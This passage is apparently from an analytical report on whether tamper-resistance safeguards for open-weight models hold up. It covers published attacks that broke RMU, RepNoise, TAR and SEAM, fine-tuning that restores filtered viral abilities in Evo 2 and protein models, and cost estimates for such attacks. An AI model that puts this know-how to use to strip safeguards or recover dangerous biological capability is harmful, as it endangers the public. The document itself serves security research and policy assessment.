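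Minimising the cosine term directly is impractical. It is a function of gradients, so reducing it requires second derivatives, and for a model with 7 billion weights the full table of these would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM estimates the necessary products by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

*Hv* ≈ [ *g*(θ + ε*v*) − *g*(θ) ] / ε

In this formula, *H* is the table of second derivatives (not the harmful collection), *v* is a direction in the space of weights, and ε is a small distance. Wang and colleagues proved that the leading part of the error shrinks in proportion to ε, but they note that rounding errors dominate if ε is too small.

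Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Mild attacks left the protected models mostly harmless, and aggressive ones left them unusable, which they call a "no-win situation" for the attacker. Their threat model is stricter than many earlier ones because it gives the attacker the weights and a free choice of fine-tuning settings. Several previous teams had assumed the attacker worked through a company's fine-tuning service. Their attacks also included low-rank fine-tuning, which had beaten TAR.

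However, the formula for Δ*E* describes one small step from the published weights, and does not guarantee that the gradients stay opposed after the weights have moved. The argument also depends on the attacker's gradient resembling the defender's *g*ₐ. Wang and colleagues drew their attack examples from the same public collection as the harmful examples used to train the defence, though they kept the two sets separate. The two gradients were therefore likely to be similar in their tests, but an attacker with different data might overcome the defence, as could happen with RepNoise.

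Attackers can also defeat safeguards against harmful fine-tuning by tampering with the model without using harmful data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such attacks raised success rates against SEAM and TAR from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports substantial increases on three other models.

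Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of both defences, on different data than SEAM's inventors used. Their results are therefore more about the two methods than about any particular model the inventors tested, and a copy of SEAM trained differently might be sturdier. The results also do not contradict Wang and colleagues, whose claims were about fine-tuning on harmful data.

### Four defences, four intervals

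The table shows the time from the first public version of each defence to the first clearly dated failure that outsiders published. It excludes failures that the inventors reported themselves. If these were included, the interval for both RMU and TAR would be zero.

| Defence | First public claim | Failure published | Interval | Found by | Inside the claimed threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
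| RMU | March 2024 | September 2024 | about 6 months | Łucki and colleagues | No. The claim covered attackers who could only send prompts |
| RepNoise | 23 May 2024 | 10 December 2024 | about 6½ months | Qi and colleagues | Yes |
| TAR | 1 August 2024 | 10 December 2024 | just over 4 months | Qi and colleagues | Yes, as first stated |
| SEAM | May 2025 | May 2026 | about 12 months | Kuo and colleagues | No. The claim covered harmful fine-tuning |

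The middle of this range is a little over six months. RepNoise may have lasted a shorter time than the table suggests. If the first version of the TAR paper, which Tamirisa and colleagues posted on 1 August 2024, already reported that RepNoise failed against their attacks, the interval falls to ten weeks. However, those attacks used their own data, and Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged that RepNoise was weak against attacks using different data. December therefore remains the better date for a failure under the conditions the claim covered.

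Whether a failure falls within the threat model can also depend on the version of the paper. The final version of the TAR paper, from February 2025, describes an attacker with a limited computing budget and gives 500 steps as an example. By that standard, the 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated fall outside the claim. Narrowing a claim after a failure is honest, but anyone who had relied on the August version would have been relying on a false claim, and could not have withdrawn weights published in the meantime.

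Each interval includes the time before anyone became interested in the defence, the time the testers took to do the work and the time they took to write it up, so the intervals are not evidence that a new defence provides about six months of safety. The successful attacks on TAR needed less than an hour of computing. An attacker who cared about one particular model could start on the day of its release and would not need to write up the results.

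For the same reason, SEAM's twelve months are weak evidence that it is sturdier than TAR. It may be sturdier, or fewer people may have looked at it, or they may have spent their time on the kind of fine-tuning attack it was designed to stop.

### What held when one group tested many models

TamperBench, the shared toolkit from February 2026, allows a more even comparison than separate re-tests do. For each pairing of its 21 models and nine attacks, its developers tried many settings and kept the altered model that gave the most harmful replies while losing no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

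They imposed this limit because a ruined model is of little use to an attacker. Without the limit, one defended model appeared to have become highly harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had dropped from 40% to zero. The model had stopped refusing but could no longer give competent help, so a study that counted only refusals would have recorded a successful attack.

With the limit in place, every one of the 21 models was still vulnerable to at least one attack. The toolkit scores harmful replies from 0 to 1, taking account of how useful they are as well as whether the model complied, and the worst score for each model came out at roughly 0.7 or more. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two of them, Triplet and TAR, make an instructive comparison:

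| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average score over malicious attacks | Worst score | MMLU-Pro accuracy before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.77 | 0.88 | 44% |
| Triplet | about 0.52 | about 0.87 | 44% |
| TAR | not compared here | about 0.67 | 16% |

Triplet lowers the average by about a third and leaves the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy unchanged, but it does almost nothing against the worst attack, so it is of practically no use to a developer worried about a determined attacker.

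TAR reduced the worst score by 0.21, so some of its protection survived. But the model had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it. It scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, not far above the 10% or so expected from guessing on a test where most questions have ten possible answers. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of the loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. A weaker model also gives less useful help with harmful requests, so some of the 0.21 may be due to damage to the model rather than resistance to tampering.

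The ability test used only 140 questions, so an accuracy of 44% has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 44% to 16% is much too large for sampling error to explain. TamperBench's developers tried all five defences on a single base model, so the results could differ on another.

The result for accidental loss was more encouraging. Qwen3-8B, which had no added defence, averaged 0.34 after harmless fine-tuning, while comparable Llama models averaged between 0.41 and 0.62. A company that only wants to train a model on its own documents might therefore reduce this loss through its choice of base model. The difference was much smaller after malicious fine-tuning.

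### Turning the cases into a base rate

If a developer knows only that a new defence has passed its inventors' tests, the table of intervals offers a crude starting point for estimating how likely the defence is to fail once outsiders examine it. All four defences in the table failed within about a year against somebody who held the weights.

Taking this as a failure rate of 100% would be silly with four cases. A standard correction, the rule of succession, starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then updates on the cases. After *k* failures among *n* defences, it puts the chance that the next one fails at

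(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With four failures in four, that gives 5/6, or about 83%. Counting only the two failures inside the claimed threat model lowers the estimate to 3/6, or 50%. The lower estimate is fairer to the inventors, but attackers have no reason to stay inside a threat model, so the 83% is more relevant to a release.

The four cases are not a random sample of published defences, although both numbers were calculated as if they were. RMU and SEAM are in the table because outsiders broke them, and a defence that nobody has broken can't appear in a table of failures.

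Publication makes this worse. A researcher who breaks a well-known defence has a paper. One who tries for a month and fails has a much less interesting result, and will have trouble persuading reviewers that a better attacker wouldn't have succeeded. Let *p* be the true share of defences that fail when somebody tests them, *b* the chance that a tester publishes a successful break, and *s* the chance that a tester publishes an unsuccessful attempt. The share of failures among published tests is then

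*pb* / [ *pb* + (1 − *p*)*s* ]

If the true failure rate is 50%, and testers publish 90% of breaks but only 10% of unsuccessful attempts, the formula gives a break rate of 90% among published tests. Four published tests would then all be breaks about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). So four failures out of four are quite compatible with half of all tested defences holding up.

Selection bias can also make the observed failure rate too low. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR partly for their clear threat models. Inventors who state a threat model are probably more careful than average, and the defences of less careful inventors may go untested because the claims are too vague to refute or the methods too obscure to be worth the effort. If outsiders tested only the best-specified third of defences and broke 70% of them, while 95% of the others would have failed if tested, the true failure rate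 would be about 87%.

Untested defences could change the estimate substantially. In reviewing earlier work, Wang and colleagues name 13 methods besides SEAM for hardening models against harmful fine-tuning or against the recovery of unlearned material. Four of these 14 methods are in the table. The failure rate for the whole group would be 4/14, or 29%, if the other ten all withstood determined outsiders, and 100% if they all failed. The group is loose, since several of the methods were meant for companies' fine-tuning services and their inventors may never have claimed that they would protect published weights.

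Neither extreme seems likely. Wang and colleagues cite work finding that most existing defences remain vulnerable to stronger attacks, and TamperBench found no defence that kept the worst score low. At least two of the ten, Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine, have also had some testing, because Wang and colleagues ran them as comparisons for SEAM. But a team that runs a rival's method as a comparison is usually trying to show that its own does better, and has little reason to spend months looking for the rival's weakest point.

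Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the nine image defences from 2018 as a group from one conference, so their choice of individual targets explains much less of the result than it might in the other cases. They broke seven of the nine (78%), counting the partial break, and the rule of succession puts the chance of breaking another such defence at 8/11 (73%). Image defences are a different subject, so these figures can't settle the rate for tamper resistance, but they make it harder to believe that the language-model failures mostly reflect selective publication.

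Every defence in the table had passed its inventors' tests, including the two that failed against attacks their inventors had claimed they would stop. Inventors rarely publish a defence that fails its own main tests, so passing them is only weak evidence that a defence will last. For a method known only from such tests, a failure rate of around 70% seems a reasonable guess, though 50% or 90% would be easy to justify. With a 70% failure rate, a developer would give a 30% chance to the tests being representative. If the developer is also 80% sure of each of the two later premises, given the ones before it, they should be about 19% sure of all three.

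That estimate applies to defences meant to suppress something a model has already learned. None of the four methods in the table keeps the dangerous material out of the training data, and TamperBench didn't test any method that does.

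## Data filtering as a reason to release

Unlike the defences that failed, data filtering removes dangerous material before a model can learn it, so fine-tuning should have nothing to uncover. Filtering has held up better than safeguards added to a finished model, and several developers have released the weights of models trained on filtered data. These releases can help us examine the third premise, that a test result applies to the released model and to the ability people fear. The best evidence that filtering lasts comes from language models built for research, but the best-known releases are models that predict DNA or proteins.

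### Filtering in a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to exclude biology documents that might help somebody make a weapon. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

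Their filter searched every document for a list of technical terms and flagged the roughly 8% that contained enough of them. In the strictest version, the team discarded every flagged document. In a milder one, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

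O'Brien and colleagues measured how much biosecurity knowledge the filtered models lacked, using a revised set of the questions that TAR's developers had used. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original questions, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. The researchers removed questions that three other models had guessed from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, on which the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on unrelated subjects.

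The team then fine-tuned the models on technical text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacks included low-rank fine-tuning, which had beaten TAR. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models' resistance as substantial, and the UK AI Security Institute says filtering outperformed defences added after training by more than ten times.

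The filtered models also passed the check that Qi and colleagues had proposed for unlearning. Further training on encyclopedia articles did not change their scores, while the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not just hidden.

How much knowledge filtering removes depends on the filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, leaving about two thirds of it.

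The *Deep Ignorance* models are also far less capable than a model that a company would hesitate to publish. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard version of the test, did not train any of the models to follow instructions, and describe them as uncompetitive with other open models of their size. They also drew the filter's list of terms from the same collection of documents that they later used for the attack. This made the attack data very relevant. But it also meant that the filter targeted almost exactly what the test covered, whereas a developer filtering for a real danger has a less clearly defined target.

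Filtering removes knowledge from a model but not the ability to use that knowledge when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that somebody who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair for a small model answering factual questions, but less convincing for a model that can search hundreds of papers and work out what follows from them.

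Facts also seem easier to filter out than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. By the same reasoning, hacking skill would probably be hard to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming skill. A good result for biology therefore gives little assurance about releasing a model like GLM-5.3, where the main worry is cyberattacks.

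### What ten thousand steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, though it is far more than the 500 or so that TAR withstood. They reason that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing, code and expertise to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps add very little to the cost.

They reported that the attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, but gave no price. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treated the 17 hours as the total for four fine-tuning runs. They estimated that a single run that changes all the weights costs about $50, assuming a rent of $5 per chip per hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost 17 × 2 × $5 = $170 at the same rate.

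O'Brien and colleagues say their filtered models resisted the run, whereas Maiwald and colleagues say it was enough to recover the lost performance and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That would put the computing part of the removal cost, *R*, under $100. If the models did resist the run, it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on that part of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues think it likely that other attacks would work better than theirs, and even ten runs at the higher price would cost only $1,700.

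Gathering the data may cost an attacker more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 relevant documents ready to train on, but the people who built that collection and its matching benchmark reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to gather suitable text. Dangerous text would probably be harder to collect than the fairly harmless documents used in its place. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much the effort put into a collection affects how well fine-tuning on it works, so their figure is a guess. It also applies only to attackers who don't already have the data.

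This makes the claim conditional on who is attacking. The University of Oxford (2025) left out that condition when it announced the study. It quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but the paper reports resistance to a particular amount of training.

### Biological models published without viral data

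Biological models learn from sequences such as DNA and proteins instead of text. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a string of about twenty kinds of building block. A model that predicts the next or missing piece well has usually learned something about which sequences work in living things. These models are smaller than the leading language models, and their developers typically publish the weights. Developers who worry about misuse usually leave viruses out of the training data as a safeguard.

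The best-known case is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. The team published it in February 2025 in sizes up to 40 billion parameters, along with its code and training data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, explains that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. They wanted to keep the published model from spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

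Brixi and colleagues checked that the exclusion had worked in the published model. Evo 2 predicted the excluded sequences poorly, and the probabilities it gave to mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it produce viral proteins, the output was effectively random. Brixi and colleagues also warned that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure", so they claimed only that the weights lacked the ability as published.

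The public announcement was worded less carefully. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) said the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about the excluded pathogens, but did not mention further training.

The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, took similar precautions. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) quote their explanation in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. The developers filtered out sequences unique to viruses, as well as those of agents and toxins officially listed as dangerous, "to reduce the capability of ESM3-open on these sequences". They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. In that explanation, they claim only to have reduced the model's capability and make no promises about the effects of further training.

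### What fine-tuning brought back

Evo 2 had been public for eight months when Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, published BioRiskEval, a set of tests for restored abilities. They applied it to the version with 7 billion parameters. One test uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a collection of sequences *D*:

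perplexity = exp( *E*(θ, *D*) )

*E* is the average prediction error from the formula for RepNoise. For DNA, a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to guessing at random among the four letters, and a perplexity of 1 is perfect prediction.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses, left out one species, and tested the model on that species. After 0.72 hours of fine-tuning on one data-centre chip, the model predicted the left-out species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. At $4 an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues use for this kind of chip, the run would cost about $3.

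Recovery was weaker for more distantly related viruses. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus, the grouping above species, a much longer training run lowered perplexity by only about 20% in one case and made no significant difference in another. An attacker would therefore need data fairly close to the virus of interest.

The second test measured how well the model predicts which mutations help or harm a virus, which is closer to the ability people fear than predicting letters is. The score is the correlation with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no skill and 1 means a perfect ranking. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without a filter. This took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116 at the same rate.

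Another result suggests that relevant information can still be uncovered in a model trained on filtered data. Wei and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to several thousand laboratory results. On the published weights, with no fine-tuning, it reached a correlation of 0.159. A similar probe for viral virulence, fitted to just 37 examples, reached 0.46 on a different measure of correlation. Brixi and colleagues had found no skill at judging mutations because they looked at the probabilities that Evo 2 assigns to sequences. Evo 2's internal activity apparently contained some of the relevant information, presumably learned from the organisms that the filter allowed.

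These abilities are still weak. Wei and colleagues call the correlation for mutations modest and write that their findings do not directly show a real-world threat. They conclude only that developers should not rely on filtering alone.

Black and colleagues reported a more limited recovery in November 2025. They fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that harm people. They also trained a control copy on viruses that infect only bacteria, to separate the effect of the excluded data from that of any extra training.

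After training on 110 viruses, the trained copy's median perplexity on 12 held-out harmful viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55. The control copy reached 3.73, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. Median perplexity on the training viruses fell to 2.16, but the small improvement on unseen viruses suggests that much of this drop was memorisation.

They also tested whether the model could pick out mutations with one property relevant to misuse, in a virus absent from all its training data. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random mutation with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The published model and the control copy did no better than chance, and the model fine-tuned on harmful viruses reached 0.59. An existing specialist tool scores 0.8, so for this task a malicious user would gain nothing by restoring Evo 2.

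Black and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could recover. Limited computing power forced them to cut the length of DNA the model can process at once, and they did not test its ability to generate sequences. Their result is best taken as evidence that recovery is possible, but how much an attacker could recover is still unknown.

### Comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones

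Neither study could measure how much the filter had reduced Evo 2's abilities, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training their own models. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others on data without viral proteins.

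Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. The effect grew with model size, because larger models learn more from whatever is in their data and so lose more when a developer leaves something out. Between the smallest model and the largest, the correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the two gains were practically equal, at 0.232 and 0.231.

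The same seems to hold for language. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering removes more ability from larger models. They also found that removing individual tokens damages useful abilities less than removing whole documents does, for the same loss of the unwanted ability. Both results on model size favour the third premise, since they suggest that small experiments understate how much filtering suppresses in a large model.

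A tamper-resistance claim requires an ability to be suppressed at release and to remain hard to recover afterward. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of the training data, and counted an ability as recovered once the model matched the unfiltered one of the same size. The table shows how much computing it took to recover the ability to predict viral sequences, using the group of viruses that took longest in the detailed comparison. The paper gives a price only for the largest model, and the other prices in the table use the same conversion from computing to money.

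| Parameters | Computing for full recovery (10¹⁸ operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Restoring the ability to judge mutations cost less, about $16 to $23 at the largest model size. At 650 million parameters, recovery for the viruses that the team classed as pathogens of concern took only about a third as much computing as for those in the table.

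Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the trend is hard to extend. Cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters between the two largest sizes, but nearly with the square between the two sizes before that. Starting from $80 at 3 billion parameters, these growth rates give about $1,100 and $14,000, respectively, for a model of 40 billion parameters. Even the measured costs are uncertain, because the team trained each model only once. They also note that recovery took a growing share of the original amount of training as their models got larger, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for language models.

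The real cost could be lower than the table shows, because Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack. An attacker also may not always need the excluded data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in judging viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so the filter still made a difference. But training on harmless data restored part of the ability, which did not happen when O'Brien and colleagues trained their language models on encyclopedia articles.

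### Why language and biological models may differ

Filtered data is harder to find for language models, which probably helps explain why filtering looks more durable in them than in biological models. Computing costs do not explain the difference, since the attack on *Deep Ignorance* would cost $50 to $170 and restoring the largest protein model at most $79. Public databases hold genetic and protein sequences in a standard format, labelled by organism, so most of what a developer leaves out is easy to find, and Maiwald and colleagues therefore did not count the cost of finding it. Technical prose on a dangerous subject is scattered among harmless documents, and it takes expertise to tell which of it is relevant and correct. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the text they had filtered out.

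The tests differ too. Maiwald and colleagues mainly tested their models on the task that fine-tuning trains, which is predicting pieces of viral proteins. A language model has to learn facts from technical prose and use them to answer questions worded quite differently, so it could recover more slowly even with equally good data.

Closely related viruses also have similar sequences, which is probably why Evo 2 needed so little fine-tuning to predict a species it had no data on. A detail of laboratory procedure is harder to infer from related facts, at least for a small language model, but a more capable one might infer it, or look it up and use it immediately. Filtering may therefore lose some of its advantage in language models as they improve. Protein models like ESM-2 cannot easily look things up, although Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for models that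 retrieve related sequences.

A developer of a biological model therefore cannot cite the 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* as evidence for its own filter. The result transfers better to other language models, but the developer of a leading language model would be relying on an experiment with far weaker models that could not search for information on their own.

### The case for filtering anyway

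Filtering can be worthwhile even if it can be undone. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes filtering as a way to slow or deter adversaries, not block them. Undoing it has historically taken time and skill. Many people who download a biological model could not fine-tune it competently, and some who might misuse it on impulse would not bother. Filtering is also cheap and seems to do little harm to other abilities. A developer who has already decided to publish a model therefore has good reason to filter its data, unless the model is meant for research on the excluded viruses. Black and colleagues point out that weaker models of viruses could hold back work on vaccines.

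The skill barrier is getting lower because coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, can do some of the work that used to require a specialist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) predicts that they will get better at reproducing biological models from published descriptions. Fine-tuning a model whose weights are already available should usually be easier than reproducing one. As with refusals, one capable person can restore a model for everyone else.

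Scarce data could be a more lasting barrier. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving some groups of viruses out of the training data mostly affected performance on those groups, so their models needed data on a group to become good at it. They regard this as encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive data. If a developer filtered out sequences that attackers could not obtain elsewhere, the table of costs would no longer apply, because the attackers would have nothing suitable to train on. This could work for data that researchers have yet to produce, but it cannot do much about sequences that have been in public databases for years.

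### Whether a filter decided a release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) states that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson write that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse. Whether any of these releases involved false assurance depends partly on whether the developer would have withheld the model without the filter.

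The Evo 2 paper supports the institute's general point. Brixi and colleagues list the exclusion of viral data, along with safety evaluations and advice from outside experts, among the steps they took to reduce risk before publishing. They do not write that they would have kept the weights private had they included that data. Their main argument for openness is that other researchers can examine, reproduce and build on the model.

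The order of events makes it hard to tell whether the filter led to the release. A team has to choose its training data before it trains, and Evo 1, the previous model, also excluded viruses. The Evo 2 team may well have intended to publish from the start and left out viruses for that reason. In that case, the plan to release led to the filter. No one can settle this by asking how dangerous Evo 2 was before the filter, because there was no earlier version without it.

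There is less evidence on ESM3-open. In the passages that Black and colleagues quote, its developers describe what data they removed and what effect they wanted, but they do not say that the release depended on the filtering. Brixi and colleagues list the largest ESM3 model, with 98 billion parameters, as closed, so the developers released a filtered model and held back a bigger one. That might mean that the filter mattered to them, or only that they wanted to keep their best model for themselves.

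The developers' statements show that filtering was part of the public case for releasing these models, but not that it decided either release. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might defeat the filter, and did not claim that it was durable. But someone who relied on the Arc Institute's announcement could easily have become more confident than the evidence justified.

The releases may still have been reasonable. The restored versions of Evo 2 had modest abilities, and a specialist tool outperformed one of them on the task that Black and colleagues chose. If Evo 2's abilities are similarly limited on other tasks, publishing it was acceptable because it could do little harm with or without the filter. The safety checks that Brixi and colleagues describe covered the model as published, but not what it could do after fine-tuning. The Arc Institute had trained Evo 2 for several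 months on more than 2,000 chips, whereas the longest recovery run that Wei and colleagues priced would have taken little more than a day on one chip.

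## Why durability claims come out stronger than the evidence

The public announcements of Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance* both left out qualifications that the scientists had put in their papers. Claims can come to overstate the evidence without anyone lying, through the choice of attacks, the way researchers average the results, and the details that later writers leave out.

Most of the people who make, use and repeat tamper-resistance claims would also benefit if the claims were true. Many of these benefits are documented, but their influence on what people wrote is much harder to show and is nearly always inferred.

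### What defence authors gain

Researchers who publish a defence need people to read about it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies on the incentive to write eye-catching abstracts and introductions. James and colleagues start from the view that claims are rarely outright false but often exceed the evidence. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences, and eight language models scored how far each claim went beyond the evidence in the rest of the paper. The scores are mostly machine judgments, though two human evaluators rated a sample of 30 claims and agreed with the models fairly well.

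Medical researchers call such overstatement spin and have studied it for longer. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 earlier reports, found that spin was common, with the highest rates in clinical trials. The review suggests that people who run a trial may want to present a disappointing result favourably. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* looks for spin in papers about machine-learning models for cancer, using criteria adapted from other kinds of medical study. None of this work measures overstatement in papers on tamper resistance, but it makes some overstatement there likely, even if the researchers are not unusually careless or dishonest.

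Researchers who build a defence also choose the attacks used to test it. When an attack broke an early version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues sometimes added a short form of it to the attacks used in TAR's training. After one such repair, the biosecurity score under attacks of that type fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average score over all 28 test attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%.

Using test results to repair a defence is a sensible way to improve it, and the repair seems to have helped against other attacks too. But because those results guided the design, the final score was no longer an independent check on it. An attack the team had not thought of could not have led to a repair or lowered the score.

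Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose a team builds ten equally good versions of a defence and publishes the one that scores best in testing. If chance shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the published score will on average be about 7.7 points too high (1.54 × 5).

A shortage of computing power could also explain weak tests, though the evidence for this is thinner. A 1,000-step attack on TAR probably cost under $20, so running 28 such attacks with the training examples in five different orders would cost at most about $2,800. Tamirisa and colleagues also compared TAR with four other methods in biosecurity. Testing all five this way would cost as much as $14,000, a noticeable expense for many university groups. In TAR's case, however, the known reason the order did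 not vary was a software default.

### What developers and officials gain

A developer that trusts a safeguard to last has a reason to publish a model it would otherwise keep private. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and could become liable if malicious people can easily adapt their models to cause critical harm. A developer could also cite a tamper-resistant safeguard as evidence that it took such care, which may give it some legal protection.

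That last step is an inference, because the legal argument comes from researchers proposing a defence, not from a company explaining a release. Developers also have a reason to make modest claims, since a company that promises durability will look careless if somebody removes the safeguard a week later. Thinking Machines, for instance, disclaimed any reliance on refusals when it published Inkling.

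As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open AI, and the US government sees strategic value in advanced open-weight models. These governments would also have to deal with the consequences of serious misuse. A lasting safeguard would spare them from choosing between restricting open models and accepting the danger.

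Tamirisa and colleagues offered TAR in their paper as a valuable tool for regulators as well as developers. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, who presented the work in a short talk in October 2024, described the choice between the benefits of open models and the risk from terrorists as being caught between a rock and a hard place. Advocates of openness also want a way out of this dilemma. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes opening models in tiers according to how safe they have proved to be, and more models would qualify for greater openness if safeguards survived tampering.

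Officials and advocates have a clear interest in durable safeguards, but there is no comparable evidence that any of them accepted a weak claim because it was convenient. They may have lacked the time or expertise to check. Either explanation could have the same effect on a release, but the remedy would differ, because an official who lacks expertise can ask for an outside test, while one who wants a particular answer may not ask for one.

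### How an average hides the attack that works

The main results for TAR give one figure for each subject, the average score after 28 attacks. For biosecurity it was 31.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the 57% to 60% for the other methods. This average doesn't show that the two attacks using low-rank fine-tuning broke the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues were open about the averaging and also published the individual results.

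A simplified example shows how little those two attacks could affect the average. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 60%:

(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5

An attacker who uses either of the two successful attacks gets a model that scores 60%, but a reader who sees 27.5% will probably conclude that the defence held.

The real figures are similar. Even if both low-rank attacks had restored the undefended model's full 70.5%, the other 26 attacks would have averaged about 28.3%, so two complete failures of the defense would have raised the headline average by only 3 percentage points.

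The average also depends on how many unsuccessful attacks the tester includes. If *m* of *n* attacks succeed in the simplified example, then

average = 25 + 35 × *m*/*n*

Adding 26 more attack variants that fail would lower the average from 27.5% to about 26.3%, so a longer list of attacks can make a defence look stronger even though it is just as easy to break. The highest score doesn't have this problem, because it can only stay the same or rise as testers add attacks.

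Qi and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 attacks used to test TAR were variants of fine-tuning on a single dataset, with changes to settings such as the size of the training steps. The other eight used three other datasets. Qi and colleagues warn that how attacks are weighted in an average can distort what readers conclude, and that proper sampling should account for clusters of similar attacks.

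Survey statisticians have a standard way of estimating how much information a cluster contains. If the results of any two variants have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* variants are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

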